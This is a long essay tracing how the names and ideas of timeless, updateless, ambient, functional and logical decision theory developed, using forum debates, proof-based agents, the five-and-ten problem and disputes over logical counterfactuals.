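TDT differs from Dai's algorithm in the condition after the vertical bar. A TDT agent first takes account of what she knows about the world, then imagines her computation giving another output. In counterfactual mugging, she knows that the coin landed heads. Her output doesn't affect the coin, so the coin stays heads while she compares her options, and paying costs her $100.

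A TDT agent does not always hold her observations fixed, though. Yudkowsky's post lists Parfit's hitchhiker among the problems that TDT solves. In that case, a driver rescues a traveler from the desert only if he predicts that she will pay him once she is safe in town. By the time she decides whether to pay, she has seen that he rescued her. A comment in the discussion explains that she still pays because she computes that if her procedure had output "refuse", he would have left her behind. Her rescue depends on her output, so it changes when she supposes a different output, whereas the coin does not. A later commenter, however, understood TDT to fail in the hitchhiker case.

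Drescher raised a more basic objection in the same thread. He suggested that TDT assumes the answer to Newcomb's problem that it ought to justify, because it connects the agent and the predictor's simulation of her to one node. He thought this would matter more for agents who are only roughly alike, where nobody can tell from the description alone whether they share a node. He proposed Metacircular Decision Theory, in which the agent also chooses which facts to hold fixed, based on which selection would lead to the best result. His objection also applies to Dai's algorithm, since M must somehow represent the same connections.

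Yudkowsky's post called the rival proposal Nesov and Dai's "updateless decision theory". A commenter (evidently Nesov, judging by the reply) shortened this to UDT and defined it as the choice of a whole strategy, a function from states of knowledge to actions. He said TDT instead chooses an action in each state of knowledge, so by his definition "TDT isn't a UDT". He was using UDT as the name of a kind of theory. He then called UDT "a rather vacuous statement". It makes an agent consistent over time more or less by definition, and doesn't explain how to choose the strategy.

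This criticism of the definition seems right. "Choose the best strategy" does not settle Newcomb's problem, because a causal theorist who evaluates strategies after the predictor has left will find that the best one takes both boxes. The reply, evidently from Yudkowsky, was that Dai's version was a "genuine" updateless theory because it made the right decision locally, without needing to choose a strategy once and for all from some privileged standpoint. Yudkowsky had at first called it Dai's decision theory, and then "Nesov-Dai" as a compromise, because Nesov and Dai both seemed to think that Nesov's idea was the important one.

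Within days of the label's appearance, "updateless" was used in one comment to mean choosing a whole strategy and in the next to describe an algorithm that did not do this.

"Timeless" was no clearer. One reader took it to mean that the theory denied the reality of time, and asked for a version without that metaphysics. The reply was that the word meant only that a decision should not depend on when the agent considers it. In the thread under *Ingredients*, a commenter defending TDT likewise explained that the theory should give the same answer at different times, and "that's what makes it a timeless decision theory". But in counterfactual mugging, TDT's answer changes. Before the toss, a TDT agent would bind herself to give the money, but after heads she would keep it. Dai's agent gives the same answer at both times, so his theory fits this sense of "timeless" better than TDT does.

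Even when described without the names "timeless" and "updateless", the two algorithms differ on whether an agent who has seen heads should hand over the $100. UDT pays and TDT refuses. Their proponents mostly agreed, however, because Yudkowsky never defended refusing and treated the case as an open problem for his theory. His 2010 paper, *Timeless Decision Theory*, kept the name and presented TDT as an extension of causal decision networks.

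The two theories also differed in how they work out what an output leads to, which neither name conveys. A commenter, evidently Dai, compared his own formulation with Yudkowsky's and suggested that Yudkowsky had a "causal" timeless theory and he had an "evidential" one, using "timeless" for both. Yudkowsky's agent cuts a node out of a graph and sets it, while Dai's would take "S is equivalent to this strategy" as a provisional axiom and see what follows.

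### Two copies that must differ

Dai had assumed that the best overall strategy would follow if each run of S chose its own output well. In February 2010 he published a counterexample. Two copies of an agent receive the labels 1 and 2, and each must answer A or B without communicating. Each copy gets $10 if the answers differ and nothing if they match. Both copies care about the total.

Copy 1 asks what happens if S returns A on input 1, but that doesn't settle what S returns on input 2. A and B are each worth $10 on average if she thinks the other copy is equally likely to give either answer, and nothing if she thinks it will do the same as she does. Either way, the answers tie. The copies run the same program, so if it breaks ties alphabetically, both answer A and they lose the $20.

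Hofstadter's superrational players also do badly when they have to act differently. Dai's copies have an advantage over them, because the labels allow a common plan that assigns different answers to different copies. His revised algorithm, UDT1.1, uses this. (The original then became UDT1.) In McAllister's statement, the agent no longer evaluates outputs. She evaluates each complete mapping f from inputs to outputs, by

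EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E),

finds the best one, and only then looks at her input and does what the mapping prescribes for it.

| Answer on input 1 | Answer on input 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $20 |
| B | A | $20 |
| B | B | $0 |

Two policies tie at $20, but the tie is harmless because both copies make the same calculation before looking at their labels, so they break it in the same way. If they choose the policy in the second row, copy 1 answers A, copy 2 answers B, and they collect the $20.

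Participants also disagreed about whether UDT1 needed this repair. One pointed out that a UDT1 agent succeeds if it has the right mathematical intuition, M. Suppose M assigns certainty to copy 2 answering B whenever copy 1 is choosing, and to copy 1 answering A whenever copy 2 is choosing. Copy 1 then calculates that A is worth $20 and B nothing, copy 2 calculates the reverse, and both predictions come true. Another participant called this cheating, since whoever wrote M had already picked the strategy and hidden it there. They agreed about what each algorithm does with a given M but disagreed about how much a decision theory may leave to a component that nobody has specified, a disagreement that doesn't depend on the labels UDT1 and UDT1.1.

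### What "updateless" covered by 2010

By this time "updateless" covered three ideas, and a person could accept one without the others. The first is that an agent does not condition on her observations when she weighs the possible worlds. The second is that she chooses a policy rather than a single act. The third is that she treats her choice as a logical fact, the output of a computation, which can matter wherever anything depends on that output.

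Counterfactual mugging shows how they differ. Suppose an agent chooses among policies but first conditions on heads. The policy "give if heads" is then certain to cost her $100, so she rejects it. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) argues in a formal setting that, to act as she would ideally have committed to acting, an agent has to choose her decision rule *and* stop conditioning on what she observes. For that reason the paper prefers the term "updatelessness" to "policy selection". Suppose instead that she chooses a policy by its value before the toss but treats the prediction as already fixed. Giving then costs her $100 half the time and gains her nothing, an average loss of $50, so she again refuses.

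UDT1 recommends giving without comparing complete policies, but it still in effect chooses one line of a policy, because it chooses what S returns on the input "heads" everywhere, including inside the predictor's forecast. Choosing one line is enough here, but not with Dai's two copies, because there the value of each line depends on the other.

An agent playing the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy has no observation to disregard. The 2023 paper confirms that updatelessness makes no difference in that dilemma, or in the "twin" version of any other game whose players move once without seeing anything first. Anyone who cites cooperation between copies as an argument for being updateless is relying on the idea about logical facts, which a follower of TDT already accepts.

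Later accounts simplified the history. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) calls theories that select policies "updateless" and describes policy selection as the first of two ideas behind Dai's 2009 theory. But the 2009 algorithm selected outputs, and explicit policy selection came with the correction six months later. The paper does give a good reason to select policies: an agent who does so can always choose a policy that responds to her observations exactly as an updating agent would, while an updating agent cannot always do the reverse. The best policy is therefore at least as good as updating when judged from before the observations. This argument won't persuade someone who thinks that, having seen heads, she should judge by what she now knows.

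Participants had trouble with the combination of ideas in UDT. In 2010, one of them explained it on the forum as choosing the strategy with the greatest expected utility, and said it was "updateless" because it uses the probabilities held before any observation. This explanation covers choosing policies and declining to condition on observations, but it omits the logical part, which took up most of Dai's original post. He admitted that his presentation was a long way from Dai's, and a reader replied that the description was not enough to give him any idea what UDT was.

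In a 2010 thread explaining UDT, a leading participant said that he had misread it. In Dai's worked examples the world-programs call S by name, so anyone can see where the agent's decision enters. He had supposed that UDT required worlds written in that form, and admitted that he "mistook this imprecise interpretation of the toy examples for the whole picture". In fact the agent has to find those places herself, and the search is part of what M does. He now thought that UDT was the same as his own preferred idea, "ambient control", stated a little less formally. He had followed the theory closely and was comfortable with not updating, but he had missed the part about logical facts, which the name "updateless" does not indicate.

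In a discussion some years later, Yudkowsky too described UDT as dividing the universe into an environment and an agent sealed off from it. He explained that the version he had seen passed the agent to the universe as a separate function. Dai replied that none of his versions did this, and quoted the passage in the 2009 post about subroutines that are merely equivalent to S. Another participant had thought that the two camps were communicating.

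Someone eventually suggested finding a better name than "updateless". Another person defended the word, replying that the theory "really does not learn from evidence", which is a problem, and that if the name sounds weird, it is because the algorithm is weird. "Telepathic" would also fit to some extent, this person added, since the existing models require the players to know an unreasonable amount about each other. The first person conceded that "updateless" did describe the theory, "just not as well as I would like". The defense is weaker than it sounds, because Dai's agent at the urn changes her predictions with every ball.

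## Acausal, ambient and logical control: an attempt to fix the words, and what followed

By 2010, forum writers had several words for the way a decision can determine something without causing it, and Vladimir Nesov tried to give each word one meaning. He did this in a side discussion under an unrelated LessWrong post, *A Proof of Occam’s Razor*. Vladimir Slepnev, a programmer who posted as cousin_it, had offered an example of "acausal control" in daily life. He suggested that if a bully attacks you, you should do as much damage as you can and ignore the harm to yourself, because you benefit if people predict that you would.

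Nesov replied that Slepnev was mixing up different things. In Nesov's scheme, acausal control is control of one possible world from another. Ambient control is deciding how your own possible world turns out, which includes deterring a bully, since you and the bully share a world. Logical control is the general case and can settle facts about any concept, even the value of all possible worlds taken together. Acausal control is one specific form of logical control.

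Slepnev accepted this but said he could never remember the new terms. He used "acausal" informally for "all kinds of winning behavior that don't seem to be recommended by CDT". His examples were one-boxing and being ready to fight so as to release undiscovered pheromones.

| | Nesov's usage | Slepnev's usage |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | ambient | acausal |
| Prisoner's dilemma with an exact copy | ambient | acausal |
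| Counterfactual mugging | acausal (the agent's answer after heads settles what she gets after tails) | acausal |
| Deterring a bully | ambient | acausal, if CDT advises against fighting back |

The two usages agree only on counterfactual mugging, though Nesov would count all four cases as logical control. Drescher's sense of "acausal", which requires that there be no causal path from the choice to the outcome, gives a third classification. Slepnev's own example would not qualify as acausal in this sense, because pheromones would reach the bully by an ordinary causal path.

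Nesov's scheme was not stable either. In the comment that introduced it, he wrote "ambient (logical) control", as if the two were the same, and only then described logical control as more general. By October he was applying ambient control to anything that a set of axioms can define, which is roughly how he had first described logical control. When Slepnev mentioned the "correct use" of these terms, Nesov answered that "correct" was too strong and that he was mostly pushing for standardization.

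The two men disagreed about labels, but the bully example also raises a real question. Nine years later Wei Dai returned to the thread to object to Slepnev's advice. He argued that a bully cannot read your source code and is poor at simulating your decisions, so your willingness to inflict heavy damage makes him only slightly more likely to expect it, and if deterrence fails, you may face arrest, a lawsuit or retaliation. Dai's objection doesn't depend on the word "acausal", but the word may have helped to create the problem, because someone who puts bullies and Newcomb's predictor in the same category can easily forget that only the predictor is right 99% of the time.

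### Controlling a program that takes no input

Nesov's idea of ambient control came with a formal model, which Slepnev had largely supplied. In *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, Slepnev (2010) writes Newcomb's problem as a short program, world(). world() calls another program, agent(), once to decide how to fill the boxes and again to work out the payoff. agent() returns 1 to take one box or 2 to take both, and it can read the code of both programs.

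Neither program takes any input, so the code of world() fixes its output, just as the digits fix the sum of 6288 and 1048. To explain what the agent can still control, *Controlling Constant Programs* (Nesov 2010) notes that she doesn't know this output. She also doesn't know what agent() returns, but her decision determines that. Once she supposes that agent() returns 1, she can deduce things about world() that she couldn't before.

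Slepnev's agent does this by looking for proofs, up to some maximum length, of statements of the form "agent() = a → world() = u". She then returns the action with the highest proven payoff. In Newcomb's problem she finds

agent() = 1 → world() = 1,000,000
agent() = 2 → world() = 1,000

and returns 1. Nesov calls such a set of statements a "moral argument" for an action, because proving it justifies the agent in acting.

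The arrow here is material implication, which is false only when its left side is true and its right side is false. Since the agent returns 1, the second statement is true whatever number is on the right, so "If agent() = 2, then world() = a billion" is also true. Slepnev argues that the agent will not prove any such statement. If it could prove that returning 2 yields a billion, it would return 2. The left side would then be true and the right side false, so arithmetic would have proved a falsehood. As long as arithmetic is sound, the option the agent is going to reject looks to it like a consistent possible world.

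Nesov adds a warning about where the decision enters. Suppose the predictor runs a different program, agent2(), which always gives the same output as agent() but looks nothing like it. Someone who marks only the call to agent() as the agent's choice will hold the prediction fixed and take both boxes. Nesov therefore wants the problem stated with no marked place for the decision. He chose the word "ambient" because the agent may exert control from anywhere. (He named the resulting theory "ambient decision theory", or ADT, which gave the forum yet another abbreviation.)

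Proof search replaces Dai's "mathematical intuition". Supposing an output now means changing whatever you can prove follows from it. Slepnev conceded that the method adds little when every call to the agent is explicit, because one could replace each call with a constant and compare the results. It is useful when the agent has to recognize agent2().

### The five-and-ten problem

The definition has a flaw that appears in about the easiest choice imaginable. An agent may take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and money is all she cares about. Write A for the bill she takes and U for her payoff, and let X be the sentence

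A = 5 → U = 5, and A = 10 → U = 0.

The second half looks plainly wrong, but an agent that searches for proofs can end up proving it. The argument uses Löb's theorem from mathematical logic: a formal system that proves "if X is provable, then X is true" also proves X.

1. Suppose X is provable, and the agent finds this proof before any other about her options. She compares $5 with $0 and takes the $5.
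2. She then has $5, so the first half of X is true. She did not take the $10, so the second half is true as well, because its left side is false.
3. So if X is provable, X is true. The agent knows her own code, and she can prove this conditional herself.
4. By Löb's theorem, X is provable.
5. She finds the proof and takes the $5.

Every sentence the agent has proved is true. She goes wrong by reading "A = 10 → U = 0" as information about what she would get by taking the $10 bill, when it is true only because she doesn't take it. She won't learn this from experience, since she never takes the bill.

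Not every proof-searching agent falls into this trap, because the third step works only if the agent knows enough about the order in which she finds proofs, as Benson-Tilsen (2014) explains in *UDT with Known Search Order*. Without that condition, the same argument would prove that she takes the $10, and arithmetic would contradict itself. But a designer could meet the condition by accident. Slepnev's later post *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, which credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem, describes a program that looks first at actions likely to have short proofs. If the world runs a long calculation before paying out the $10, the genuine proof about the $10 gets longer. The spurious proof stays about the same length because it doesn't need that calculation.

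Replacing proofs with probabilities does not remove the difficulty. A commenter on Slepnev's 2010 post imagined a world that pays 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. If the agent's reasoning module assigns 99% probability to both "action 1 → payoff 1" and "action 2 → payoff 5", the agent takes action 2 and gets 5. Both statements are then true, the first only because the agent did not take action 1. So a designer could not detect the fault by checking how often the module assigns high probability to false statements.

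### Playing chicken with the universe

Nesov found a remedy in 2011, and Slepnev built it into *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* the same year. The agent first checks whether she can prove that she will *not* take some action. If she can, she takes that action immediately. Otherwise, she looks for proofs about payoffs. To make this work in full, Slepnev gives her an oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given statement has a proof.

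In Newcomb's problem, the code of world() makes it easy to prove that taking one box yields $1,000,000. If there were also a proof that it yields $42, the two together would prove that she does not take one box. By her first rule she would then take one box, and the formal system would have proved something false. So if the system is sound, the $42 proof doesn't exist, and she compares the right numbers. The same reasoning leads her to cooperate with an exact copy in the prisoner's dilemma.

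Benson-Tilsen proved that, for a class of simple agents who know their own search order, the only search strategies that guarantee the best result are this trick and a close equivalent, which is to look first for proofs of the best conceivable payoff. He wasn't wholly satisfied with the trick, because the agent deliberately sabotages her knowledge of herself, and it is unclear whether she would keep the rule if she could edit her own code. For an agent who reasons with probabilities, the nearest version of the rule may only make the neglected actions infinitely unlikely, so she would still be conditioning on something she is practically certain will not happen.

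The rule also protects an agent only when she reasons about her own choice. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* considers a trivial program that always outputs "Low", in a world that pays 3 for High, 2 for Medium and 1 for Low. This program provably never outputs "Medium", so "Medium → 3" is provable, and a proof-based evaluator may pick Medium as the program's best option. The program has no rule that would make it output "Medium" in response to a proof that it won't. Yet agents in Newcomb-like problems constantly need to work out what some other program would have done.

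### Logical counterfactuals

The proof-based approach lacks an account of logical counterfactuals, which are claims about what would happen if a program gave an output that it does not give. Material implication makes all such claims true. Conditional probability gives 0/0 if the agent is certain of her output. If she is slightly uncertain, conditioning on a different output may only tell her about malfunctions, as in the cosmic ray case. She needs a way to distinguish "if I took the $10, I would have $10" from "if I took the $10, I would have nothing".

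A commenter on the 2011 post suggested that an implication be considered "silly", in Slepnev's term, if its shortest proof works by showing that its left side is false. Slepnev replied that he could defeat this test by changing the formal system to make some proofs longer than others. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, later made a similar conjecture, and *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* presents a case against it.

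In the counterexample, action 2 yields 5. Action 1 yields 10 if ordinary arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it is not. The agent takes action 1 only if arithmetic proves that it yields 10. Such a proof would lead her to take action 1, and arithmetic could then prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out for any consistent system of this kind. So there is no such proof, and she takes action 2. But this reasoning can be carried out within arithmetic, which therefore proves "action 1 → payoff 0", because if she took action 1, the impossible proof would exist and arithmetic would be inconsistent. Intuitively this is the wrong answer, because arithmetic is consistent and action 1 would have yielded 10. Neither the chicken rule nor comparing proof lengths can help, since arithmetic never proves that she rejects action 1.

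The right answer can also be unclear. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes a game in which a person and a proof-based agent each write a number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives her own number in dollars; otherwise both get nothing. The person reasons that the agent will predict her, so she writes 9. The agent simulates her, sees the 9, and writes 1. The agent treated the person's number as fixed, since it follows from how she thinks, while the person treated the agent's number as depending on her own. An account of logical counterfactuals should settle whether the agent was right to hold the 9 fixed when the person wrote it only because of what she believed about the agent.

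As of 2026 there still seems to be no generally accepted account. Philosophers have a parallel debate about "counterpossibles", conditionals whose "if" clause is impossible. The standard theory makes them all trivially true, so it can't help an agent compare options. *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026) contributes to that debate. Even a good logic might only establish which inferences are valid from an impossible supposition, and the agent would still need to know which particular facts to change.

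Other recent work on agents does not answer this question. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) defines counterfactuals by outside intervention. One deletes the equation for a variable, sets that variable to a constant, and recomputes everything downstream. This is precise, but it does not identify the other places where the same computation occurs. Demski's *Understanding Trust* studies when an agent that can modify itself will preserve its own design. His formalism does not treat causality explicitly and relies on each decision problem to specify what a modification can affect. That is a reasonable way to make progress on trust, but whoever writes the problem has to supply the counterfactuals.

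### Whiteboards light-years apart

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith adopted the word "control" in a 2021 essay, arguing that you can control events you have no causal contact with, including past ones. In his main example, two exact copies of a deterministic AI are in identical rooms with whiteboards, too far apart for light from one to reach the other in time to affect it. If you are one of the copies and want some words to appear on the other board, you only have to write them on your own. You would fail to make the boards differ even if someone offered you ten million dollars to do it.

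The copies then play a prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs. A causal decision theorist who is 99% sure that her copy will defect values cooperation at 1% of $1,000,000, or $10,000. Carlsmith objects that she should expect the full $1,000,000 if she cooperates, because her copy will cooperate too.

Like Drescher with his raised hand, Carlsmith doesn't think that choosing changes the past. Suppose the copy was made on Monday and you choose on Friday. Your choice settles what Monday's state was going to lead to, and someone could run an untouched copy from Monday and watch it make the same choice.

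One reader of the essay pointed out that the example conceals the problem of logical counterfactuals. Suppose both twins have defected. From the description of the case, we can prove "if you had cooperated, your twin would have cooperated". We can also prove "if you had cooperated, your twin would still have defected", because the program is deterministic and known to defect on these inputs, so supposing that you cooperated creates a contradiction, from which anything follows. Carlsmith's verdict relies on the first conditional, which most people find more natural, but logic alone gives no reason to prefer it.

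Nate Soares, who wrote *Functional Decision Theory* with Yudkowsky, agreed with Carlsmith about the twins but thought Carlsmith had made them sound stranger than they are. In notes to Carlsmith that he later published, Soares argued that if the copies are exact, the word "you" refers to both bodies, so it is no surprise that both hands move when you write.

People in ordinary life share much less than a whole mind. Soares imagined facing Carlsmith in a stag hunt, a game in which both players do best if they both hunt the stag. Each recognizes the game, does the same short calculation and hunts the stag. Soares would say that the calculation controls both of them and that neither controls the other. If they were offered a bonus for producing identical drawings, they would probably fail, because a drawing depends on personal details that they don't share. He therefore concluded that his decision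 procedure can control what follows each time something runs it, and that some of those runs may be in his past, but that he himself, "Nate-in-all-his-glory", can't control the past.

Carlsmith replied that he could still imagine feeling some control over the other hunter, but expected they would soon be in "debates about the best way to talk". Soares conceded that the disagreement might depend on how one defines "you", though he thought his definition was better.

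### The same disputes without "control"

The elimination test here requires describing the cases without "control", "influence" or, because Soares questions it, "you". Once those words are removed, the two men have nothing left to disagree about in these cases. They agree that the same words will appear on both boards, that no signal passes between the rooms, and that each twin should cooperate. They also agree that the two hunters do similar calculations and would draw different pictures.

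Whether to call this relation "control" is a separate question about words, and answering it needn't change anyone's mind about what a twin should do. The word fits in one respect, because a twin who wants certain words on the distant board has a completely reliable way to get them there. But control normally runs in one direction, as when a driver controls a car, and each twin is, as Carlsmith says, equally the other's puppet. Another reader complained that "control" is a misleading word for what is only correlation.

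Carlsmith and Soares do not fully agree on the technical question of which facts vary when an agent supposes a different output. On the smoking lesion, Soares stands by the answer he gave with Yudkowsky, which is to smoke. Carlsmith is not sure this is right in cases where smoking really is evidence of the lesion. Carlsmith's essay also asks whether someone who reads about prison camps in the First World War and hopes the guards were kind has a weak reason to be kind herself, because her kindness is slight evidence of theirs. She may, if correlation is enough. But if only facts that depend on the same computation as her choice vary, it matters whether the guards were running anything like her decision procedure, which nobody has a way to test.

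The dispute is sharpest in Parfit's hitchhiker, after the driver has brought the traveler to town. Standing at a cash machine, she supposes that her procedure outputs "refuse to pay", so she has to give up one of her beliefs. Soares would have her give up the belief that she is in town, as a TDT agent would, and imagine dying in the desert. Carlsmith wondered whether she could instead give up the belief that the driver predicts accurately. On that reasoning, she is plainly in town, so if she refuses, the driver must have made a mistake, and she keeps her $10,000.

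Soares answers that her decision procedure does not determine whether the driver reasons well, and he proposes dividing the problem into cases. Suppose there is a 95% chance that the driver reasons correctly about her and a 5% chance that he in effect tosses a coin, so that overall he is right 97.5% of the time. Everyone agrees that she should keep the money if he tossed a coin. But if he reasoned correctly, refusing to pay means she is left in the desert. When the cases are weighted by their probabilities, she should pay.

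The division into cases is sound only if the probability of each case stays the same whichever option the traveler considers. One-boxers and two-boxers already interpret this requirement differently in Newcomb's problem. It is plausibly met when the driver is known to make mistakes at a fixed rate for reasons unrelated to her. But a traveler who knows only that the driver has been right 97.5% of the time doesn't know that his errors arise this way, and Carlsmith doubted that an accuracy figure can always be treated as a mixture of perfect reasoning and guesswork.

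## From UDT to FDT and LDT: one family under changing names

In his argument with Carlsmith about the hitchhiker, Soares defended functional decision theory (FDT), which he and Yudkowsky had introduced in 2017. Their paper presents FDT as "an entirely new decision theory" and lists Dai's 2009 post among half a dozen works with similar ideas. Forum readers already knew a very similar theory called UDT, and some asked why the name had changed.

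### Why the 2017 paper says "FDT"

Most of the answers evidently came from Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He wrote that people had by then used "UDT" for many quite different approaches, that "UDT1.1" was less ambiguous but cumbersome, and that plain "UDT" seemed less likely to catch on. He also thought FDT was easier to explain to professional decision theorists, because the paper formulates it much like CDT, while Dai's formulations are closer to EDT.

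The name "FDT" also covered less than "UDT" did. Bensinger had heard someone describe UDT as FDT plus a theory of anthropics, the study of how to reason about one's own place among possible observers. On that theory, only decisions and the weights behind them matter, and it makes no sense to ask what one should expect to experience. A person can reject this theory and still choose by supposing different outputs of her decision procedure, so Bensinger found it useful to have a separate name for that way of choosing.

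Soares recalled a reason that Bensinger had left out: Dai had declined to be a co-author partly because he did not share the paper's focus on causal-graph-style reasoning about outputs that a procedure does not give. Dai then explained that he preferred to condition on a statement such as "source code X outputs policy Y", using probabilities that allow for uncertainty about logic. This seemed simpler to him, and he knew of no compelling argument for the graphs, though he was happy for others to explore them. He had also published UDT in the evidential form, so people would have wondered what had changed his mind if he had co-authored the paper.

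Dai had noticed the same difference in 2009, when he contrasted Yudkowsky's "causal" theory with his own "evidential" one. In a footnote to the 2017 paper, Yudkowsky and Soares allow for an evidential version of FDT, if someone can define conditional probabilities that work when the condition is a false logical sentence.

The name "FDT" soon became ambiguous too. Bensinger said it was meant for the whole family of UDT-like views, though a similar explanation limits it to the family's "central cluster" and excludes TDT. Because the paper explains the idea in causal terms, some people began to use "FDT" for only the more CDT-like variants of UDT. In the discussion of *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, the poster says he prefers UDT to FDT "if forced to choose". That preference makes sense if FDT is a rival to UDT, but not if it is the family UDT belongs to.

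### Subjunctive dependence and the decision rule

Yudkowsky and Soares say that the behaviors of two physical systems "subjunctively depend" on a function when both systems compute it, as two working calculators do when they add the same numbers. If both calculators happen to be pink, their colors are not related in this way, because one would still be pink if the other were green.

Some of their examples go beyond the definition. A scribe who copies down the Paris calculator's answer does no arithmetic, but they count her notes as subjunctively dependent on the answer, since she would have written something else if it had been different. So they treat causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares instead describe a relation in which implementations of one function have identical results "for logical rather than causal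 reasons", which seems to exclude the scribe. This difference doesn't affect what an FDT agent chooses, because the agent lets the causal effects of its output vary in either case.

The decision rule in the 2017 paper is

FDT(P, G, x) = the action a that maximizes E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)].

Here P is the agent's probability distribution, G is her graph of what depends on what, x is what she has observed, and E[V | …] is the expected value of the outcome. The expression FDT(P, G, x) inside the brackets is a node in her graph that stands for the answer she is about to compute, and she can have this node without knowing the answer. Yudkowsky and Soares could not define an operator that supposes an arbitrary logical sentence to be true, so they give the agent the graph and reuse Pearl's do operator. They say that how she could learn such a graph is perhaps the largest open problem in the study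 of FDT.

In the same notation, a CDT agent maximizes E[V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x]. She sets her physical act and conditions on her observations. An FDT agent instead sets the output of her procedure, and her observations only determine *which* node she sets.

This second difference matters in counterfactual mugging. After the coin lands heads, an FDT agent chooses a value for the node that represents her response to heads. That node determines both whether she pays and what the predictor forecast, and she still assigns the coin a probability of one half. Paying is therefore still worth $4,950 on average, so she pays. A TDT agent refuses, so the two theories differ in more than name. FDT's published rule most resembles Dai's first algorithm, UDT1, which also chooses one output for one input without updating.

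Yudkowsky and Soares say in another footnote that they prefer a version in which the agent chooses among policies, as in UDT1.1. They add that the difference matters in some dilemmas with several agents, but not in any the paper discusses.

### Did FDT and LDT swap meanings?

Yudkowsky also wrote about these theories on Arbital, an online encyclopedia project, under the name "logical decision theory" (LDT). Yudkowsky, in *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, describes LDTs as a family that shares the principle he had used to sum up TDT: choose as if controlling your algorithm's logical output. He presents FDT as a formula within this family. The agent finds the policy π that maximizes

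Σ P(Q = π ▷ o) × U(o),

and then applies it to what she observes. Q is her decision algorithm, o is an outcome, and ▷ means "supposing this logical fact". TDT, with its graphs, is one special way of working out ▷, and proof-based decision theory, which searches for proofs much as Slepnev's agent does, is another. In this text, then, FDT chooses policies in its main formula and not just in a footnote.

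A forum reader later asked whether "LDT" and "FDT" had swapped meanings. In his summary of Arbital, LDT was the class of theories and FDT was the member whose logical counterfactuals were fully specified. He thought a more recent post by Soares seemed to treat LDT as the fully specified theory and FDT as an incomplete variant that relies on each thought experiment to supply the logical consequences of an output.

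He was right about LDT. Soares, posting as So8res, in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, calls FDT his current formulation and reserves "LDT" for "whatever the correct fully-specified theory in this genre is". But FDT is not the finished theory in Yudkowsky's introduction either. Yudkowsky writes that the formula "is not fully formalized", because work on ▷ was still in progress. (The reader may have been thinking of a different Arbital page.)

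| | Yudkowsky's introduction | The reader's summary of Arbital | Soares's post |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDT | a family of theories | the class of theories | the correct, finished theory (in a footnote) |
| FDT | a formula with an undefined operator | the theory with its counterfactuals fully specified | his current, unfinished formulation |

Soares does not keep to his own definition. The post begins by explaining "logical decision theory" as "FDT/UDT/etc.", which is the older sense. In the body, he predicts what "LDT agents" will do, for instance that they will take both boxes if the person who filled them wasn't responding to any forecast of their choice. This prediction holds in either sense because it depends only on what the theories have in common.

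Some members of the LDT family already run as code, so "LDT does not exist yet" is true only of the finished theory. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Computer Scientists* describes PrudentBot, a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma by proving things about its opponent's code. It cooperates with a copy of itself, defects against a program that always cooperates, and never cooperates with an opponent that defects. After it was designed, others showed that it was a special case of proof-based decision theory.

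### Vague partly by design

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill objected that FDT was badly underspecified. Abram Demski, who counts himself among its supporters, replied in the comments that the vagueness was "partly by design." As he understood it, FDT was "an umbrella term" for his institute's decision theories, meant to illustrate the critical points without too many commitments.

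One argument for an umbrella term is that people can assess a shared claim before they settle the details. In the prisoner's dilemma with an exact copy, an agent who considers what would follow from each possible output of her decision procedure will cooperate, whether she works out the consequences with a graph, a proof or a conditional probability. Causal theorists have also left details unsettled. Yudkowsky observes that many discussions of CDT treat causal counterfactuals as self-evident. Some theories under the umbrella are exact. Demski points out that UDT is well defined for a single-player game if the game's description lists every possible move and what the player knows at each point. The best policy is then the one with the highest expected utility under the game's probabilities.

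However, Yudkowsky and Soares also describe FDT as "one simple and coherent decision rule" and claim that it earns more than CDT and EDT, which has to be a claim about a particular rule. MacAskill complains that without an account of the counterfactuals, FDT is less a theory than "a promissory note". He imagines a predictor who has noticed that Scots tend to take one box and the English two, and who predicts from nationality alone. This predictor does not model anyone's reasoning, so on the most natural reading of FDT, the case is like the smoking lesion and FDT recommends taking both boxes.

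Demski accepts that this may be the right choice against such a crude predictor. He also suggests another version of the case, in which a tenth of Scots grew up with a certain fairy tale that partly explains why you, a Scot, take two boxes. If you suppose that you take one box, perhaps you should suppose that those Scots do too, though this might not be enough to change the forecast. The suggestion is reasonable, but it rather supports MacAskill's complaint, because Demski has to use his judgment to decide whose choices you should suppose change along with yours.

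Demski's broader defense is that CDT also needs someone to supply a graph. Yudkowsky and Soares note, however, that Pearl explained how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment, and nobody has done the same for other kinds of subjunctive dependence. Demski doubts that the causal structure is always easier to learn. A robot playing repeatedly against an exact simulation of itself might find it easier to infer that it controls the copy than to work out that the two run on different computers. Even so, *Cheating Death in Damascus* acknowledges that a full specification of FDT needs a theory of logical counterfactuals and of how similar two algorithms are.

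The forum post *Operationalizing FDT* tries to supply some of what is missing, starting from Parfit's hitchhiker. Once in town, the traveler has observed that the driver rescued her, and this depends on her own answer. In ordinary causal reasoning, she couldn't have already observed something that depends on her act, because its effects would still be in the future. A definition of "supposing an output" must therefore specify whether she keeps this observation or forgets it. It must also specify whether she cuts the links that run into her decision, as in intervening, or leaves them in place, as in conditioning.

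| | Keep the observation that she is in town | Forget it |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the links into the decision | refuse to pay | pay |
| Leave them in place | refuse to pay (this is EDT) | pay |

The post takes no firm position on which of the two paying versions is better, much the same question that divided Dai from Yudkowsky and Soares. One step of the post's proposed procedure still relies on intuition. An umbrella term can cover both versions, but anyone asking what "FDT" recommends when the two differ has to pick one.

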